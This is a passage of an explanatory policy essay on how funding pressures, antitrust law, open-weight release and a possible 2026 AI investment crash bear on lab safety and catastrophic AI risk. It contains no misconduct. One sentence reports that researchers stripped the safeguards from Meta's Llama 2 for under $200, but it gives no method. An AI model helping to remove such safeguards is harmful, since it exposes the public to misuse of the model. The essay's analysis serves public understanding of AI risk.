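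OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises that if another careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking antitrust law, but helping the other project would probably require an agreement between the two, which might be unlawful.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint tests, shared reports of accidents and near misses, common technical standards, and pooled compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects fear of regulators may have been the reason for that limit. Even if most such projects would survive in court, the cost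 and publicity of a case can deter companies from starting them.

Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could amend a law that already protects joint research. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.
- Congress could copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.
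- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- A group of labs could ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a particular plan before carrying it out.

New guidelines would be the quickest remedy, but they would not change the law, and private parties could still sue. An exception for pauses would go furthest but be the easiest to abuse. If the leading labs agree to stop developing new models, they save money while customers have to keep paying for the old ones. They might also use a "safety" agreement to keep out a smaller competitor. An independent evaluator should decide when a pause begins and ends, because the labs would have a financial interest in both decisions.

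The regular meetings on standards under the White House Accord are easier to defend in court than a joint pause, but they do less to slow a race.

### Giving the models away

A lab can spread power by releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Outside researchers can then study the model without asking permission, and customers don't depend on one supplier. If everybody has a similar model, the lab has no exclusive access to exploit.

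A lab that releases a model openly can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single irresponsible user may be enough to cause a disaster. Open release therefore reduces the danger from a few powerful people but increases the danger from many weaker ones.

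Open release also spreads power less than it seems to. Five companies would still own 71 percent of the compute, and a lab with a million chips could run far more copies of a free model than a university could. The case for open release is strongest for models somewhat behind the frontier, after evaluators have looked for dangerous abilities and defenders have had time to prepare. The public then gets useful models and several possible suppliers, but the labs keep exclusive use of the strongest systems during the months when that matters most.

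### A public or international project

Governments could instead build advanced AI themselves. A public project would have no shareholders to satisfy, but it would give the technology to people who already control an army and a police force. Courts and a legislature can restrain an elected government, but how well they did so would depend largely on whether they could see what a secret project was doing.

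If several governments shared control, no single leader could easily take over, and the members would have less reason to race each other. Countries already run some scientific projects this way. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has more than 20 member states, each with a vote on its council. But particle physics offers little military advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own and manage dangerous nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

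A narrower project might be easier to accept and less dangerous. Governments could reserve the most expensive stage of training for it and forbid it to sell products. Private companies would buy access to the resulting model on equal terms and compete to turn it into products. Nobody in the member states would race to train the largest model, and the project could not use monopoly profits to buy political influence. But the project's staff would still get each new model first, so outsiders would need to monitor closely how they used it.

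## What would a fall in AI investment do to the risk?

If money makes AI more dangerous, losing some of it should make AI safer, at least for a while. Investors sold AI shares heavily in the autumn of 2026, and some AI companies now find it harder to borrow. But spending on chips and data centres is still rising, so it is too early to tell whether a fall in investment would reduce the risk.

### The sell-off

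*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, two days after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. The fall took the index to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October 6 record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives several causes. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, and they already doubted the returns on AI spending. Interest rates had also risen late in the summer, which hurt smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Two of these, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half of their market value in a month.

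Prices have swung widely since then. The companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in one week of November, then regained part of it. On December 4 the index closed at 24,187, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). The fall so far is modest. The index also dropped 10 percent between June and late July (*Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (2026)) and set a new record ten weeks later.

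The Bank of England is more worried about debt than about share prices. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers often fund their own customers. Nvidia, for example, offered to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

According to Bank of England figures in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. Their debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt in their accounts, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue. Because the borrowers depend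 on each other, one failure could cut off funding to labs regardless of how careful they are.

### What companies have cut so far

OpenAI has lowered the target for its current fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January. In August, before the sell-off began, Nvidia reduced its proposed guarantee for the Ohio data centre to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026).

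Data centre projects are also failing more often, though usually not for lack of money. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that 16 American projects worth $64 billion stopped in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments blocked 11 and developers withdrew the other five. A wider count by a company that tracks regulation, reported by the *Financial Times* and relayed in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), found at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or unapproved this year. The causes included financing problems, electricity shortages and slow permits. Some of CoreWeave's bonds were trading at prices typical of companies in distress.

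The richest companies have hardly changed course. At the end of October, five of them still planned to spend as much as $828 billion this year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in the middle of the sell-off. In July, the bank UBS expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Even that forecast, a gloomy one for the industry, puts spending in 2028 about a third higher than this year.

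A mild setback might even increase AI spending eventually. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who considers the present constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". If he is right, a small correction now makes a crash less likely, and any delay to advanced AI would be short.

### How much would a crash slow AI down?

Early in the AI boom, Benjamin Todd wrote about a possible crash in AI shares. A reader of his newsletter argued that AI depends on investment much more than most technologies do, because its progress comes from exponential growth in compute and the number of researchers. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute spending would slow AI a lot. But he pointed out that share prices can crash without spending falling much, and that past investment has already paid for much of the next few years'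 growth. A cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted investors again. The reader changed his mind about how far a slump would reinforce itself.

Todd added a qualification that has become more important since. The big cloud companies used to pay for chips out of steady profits from other businesses, but they now borrow for much of their spending, so a credit crisis could force them to cut back.

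A rough calculation shows how much the existing chips would reduce the effect of a crash in investment. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It assumes that each dollar buys 40 percent more computing power every year, that no chips wear out, and that better methods normally make each chip three times as useful every year. The delays show how far effective compute would be, after two years, behind where it would have been if the boom had continued.

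| Yearly spending on new chips | Growth in capacity over two years | Delay if methods keep improving threefold a year | Delay if they improve only twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as now | 6.8-fold | None | 5 months |
| Halves and stays there | 2.0-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| Falls by 80% and stays there | 1.4-fold | 9 months | 14 months |

Computing capacity keeps growing even after an 80 percent cut, because the old chips still work and companies add a few new ones. Slower improvement in methods adds about five months to each delay. A crash could cause that slowdown, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

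The delay would grow if the slump lasted. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains that AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years and wear out quickly under heavy use. After three or four years of low investment, labs would therefore have to spend heavily just to keep the capacity they had. A commenter on the online essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* wrote that, on an optimistic projection, models in 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use at the time. The commenter thought a burst bubble might reduce that by a factor of up to three, which would still leave an increase of roughly 70 to 130 times.

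### What happened after earlier busts

The Nasdaq lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, when the dot-com bubble burst. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. But the technology barely slowed. The number of internet users worldwide roughly doubled over those three years, and the combined power of the 500 fastest supercomputers on the standard list grew about sixfold, a similar rate to before the crash.

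This comparison probably makes a crash in AI look too harmless. Governments and buyers of ordinary computers kept paying for better chips after 2000, whereas AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced ones. The dot-com companies also left behind optical fibre that lasted for decades, and newcomers bought it cheaply. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin, argues that cheap three-year-old AI chips would not help newcomers much, because the established companies could afford to run the latest ones.

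AI has had its own slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for the British government, which then ended its support for AI at most universities. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's research agency stopped funding a $3 million-a-year programme on speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University. A second winter began in 1987, when customers stopped buying the specialised computers that ran most AI programs, a market that had been worth about $500 million.

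Research continued through both AI winters. In 1976 the best program from the speech project could recognise about 1,000 words from a few speakers it knew. By 1988 another Carnegie Mellon program could do the same for speakers it had never heard. That step took twelve years, and nobody can say how much sooner it would have come with steady funding. In 1989, during the second winter, researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network, an ancestor of today's systems, to read handwritten postcodes. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train AI models doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s to 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved. AI could advance during its winters because other industries were paying for those chips. If AI investment collapsed now, chip development might slow too.

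### Would the surviving labs be more careful?

A crash would leave fewer labs. Some executives expect the hundreds of small companies that rent out AI chips to shrink to between seven and ten, according to 정. A rich technology company would probably buy a frontier lab that ran out of money, and could take over its researchers and half-finished data centres. Having fewer labs should reduce haste. In Gan's race model, a catastrophe is much less likely with two labs than with three. But a takeover would also put the strongest AI under the control of fewer companies, and a buyer might not keep protections such as the OpenAI foundation's power to stop a release.

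Smaller profits might slow a race less than one would expect. In Gan's model, labs respond to the leader's share of the industry's value, so a crash that worsened every lab's prospects equally would leave them racing as hard as before. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a lack of money makes firms less careful when there are few firms. Mergers after a crash would therefore help, but the survivors' lack of money would undo part of the benefit.

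If investment falls, labs may cut safety staff early. The benefits of safety work are slow to appear and hard to demonstrate, which is one explanation for the higher injury rates at factories short of cash. In early 2023 Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs while investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. It also eliminated an entire team working on AI ethics, as Platformer reported, although it kept its central office for responsible AI. But dismissing a safety team saves a lab very little. Compute takes up well over half of the budget at several labs, so a lab in serious financial trouble would have to run fewer experiments and train smaller models.

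The most dangerous lab might be one close to bankruptcy, because its owners have little left to lose if a hasty release goes wrong, while a success could save the company. OpenAI is not close to bankruptcy, but it is under more financial pressure to release models than it was in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its quarterly revenue had just grown by nearly 50 percent then. Revenue has since been flat for two months, partly because customers were unenthusiastic about GPT-6.2, and OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion of cash next year.

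### Who would pay for safety research?

Much of the money for independent safety research comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and a crash would shrink it. This happened on a small scale in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. His charitable fund, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million in grants, many of them for work on AI risk. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining donor, paused most new commitments of that kind while it reviewed its budget.

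Safety research may now depend even more on the fortunes of AI companies. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, most of which is in Anthropic shares. If the shares lost half their value, so would most of the pledge. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also predicts, without giving figures, that after a crash the subject would lose prestige, many donors would move on, and fewer talented young people would join. A crash could therefore give safety researchers more time but leave fewer of them, though some engineers laid off by the labs might move into safety work if anyone could pay them.

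Public money is steadier in principle. The British AI Security Institute's funding, for instance, doesn't depend on share prices. But a severe crash could cause a recession, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is already making governments less able to respond to future shocks.

### Governments and China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects American labs in a crash to lay off staff, raise prices and seek more defence contracts, since governments are more reliable customers. That would make investors' deadlines less important and military rivalry more important. Labs would also find it harder to refuse a government's demands. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when it turned down some of the Pentagon's terms in February, and a lab with three months of cash left would probably have accepted them.

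Chatham House also thinks China could gain. Its AI companies draw on state funds as well as private capital and sell cheaper models, many of them open, so they could win customers in poorer countries if American labs retreated to wealthy ones. Part of this argument now looks weak because it relied on Chatham House's belief in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but the point about funding doesn't depend on that. A larger market share would not necessarily give Chinese labs the best models, because they would still need advanced chips to build them.

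It is hard to predict how a stronger China would affect the danger. If Chinese and American labs became nearly equal, each side might cut corners to get ahead. The American government might then replace the lost private investment with public money, much as it responded to Japan's computer project in the 1980s, in which case the crash would slow the race only briefly.

### What people would conclude from a crash

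A crash would convince many people that the danger had been hype. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht argues that experts on advanced AI are especially likely to lose credibility, because they earned it by predicting faster progress than others expected. Politicians who thought the bubble had burst would trust them less. Laws against catastrophic risks would lose support first, because the case for them depends on AI becoming much more powerful. Leicht expects populist campaigns against AI to gain support instead. These might slow AI down by limiting data centres, without doing anything to keep it under control.

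Share prices measure expected profits, though, and AI can be dangerous without being profitable. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that open models are only months behind the best ones, so competition may keep AI prices low even if AI transforms the economy. The essay still concludes that a bubble would mean today's language models are not on the path to AGI. Its own example undermines that conclusion, since investors could lose money on a technology that turned out to be extremely powerful.

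The reason for a crash matters more than its size. If shares fell because new models had stopped improving, that would be real evidence that advanced AI was further away. Rising interest rates and votes against data centres helped to cause this autumn's fall, but they are almost no evidence of what AI will be able to do. Disappointing sales of one OpenAI model are slightly better evidence, but customers may simply have preferred a competitor.

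Leicht advises people who staked their reputations on rapid progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash. This may protect their credibility, but they would be silent just when governments had more time to prepare. He also thinks a crash could help by leading lawmakers to stop judging the danger by the latest product and pay more attention to the models that labs use internally.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

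A deep crash would most clearly affect when advanced AI arrives. If it lowered the chance of advanced AI by 2030 from 50 to 40 percent, and the risk given that advanced AI arrives stayed at 10 percent, the total risk by 2030 would fall from 5 to 4 percent. If poorer labs and weaker laws raised that conditional risk to 12.5 percent, the total would return to 5 percent. Over a longer period, the conditional risk would matter more and the delay less.

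| Part of the risk | Likely effect of a deep crash | Evidence that it was happening |
|---|---|---|
| When advanced AI arrives | Later, by months or a few years | Capital budgets fall below those of 2026, and the length of tasks AI can do grows more slowly a year or two afterwards |
| Care inside labs | Unclear | Labs change how long they test models, how many safety staff they employ or how often they hold models back |
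| Number of competitors | Fewer | A frontier lab merges, sells itself or stops training leading models |
| Society's preparation | More time, but less money and attention | Safety charities cut grants, and legislatures drop or weaken bills on catastrophic risk |

The first useful figures should come early in 2027, when the large technology companies announce their budgets. The research firm TrendForce forecast in the summer that nine of the largest cloud companies would raise their combined spending from $887 billion to about $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of nearly half. If the increase is closer to UBS's figure of 25 percent, growth will have slowed, but companies will still be adding chips faster than ever. Only a fall in spending would begin to test how lower investment affects the risk.

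After a fall in investment, the labs' own rules would be one of the best ways to test whether money makes them rush. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. If funding fell sharply and rivals slowed down, but Anthropic still did not restore the promise, the race for investment was probably not its main reason for dropping it.
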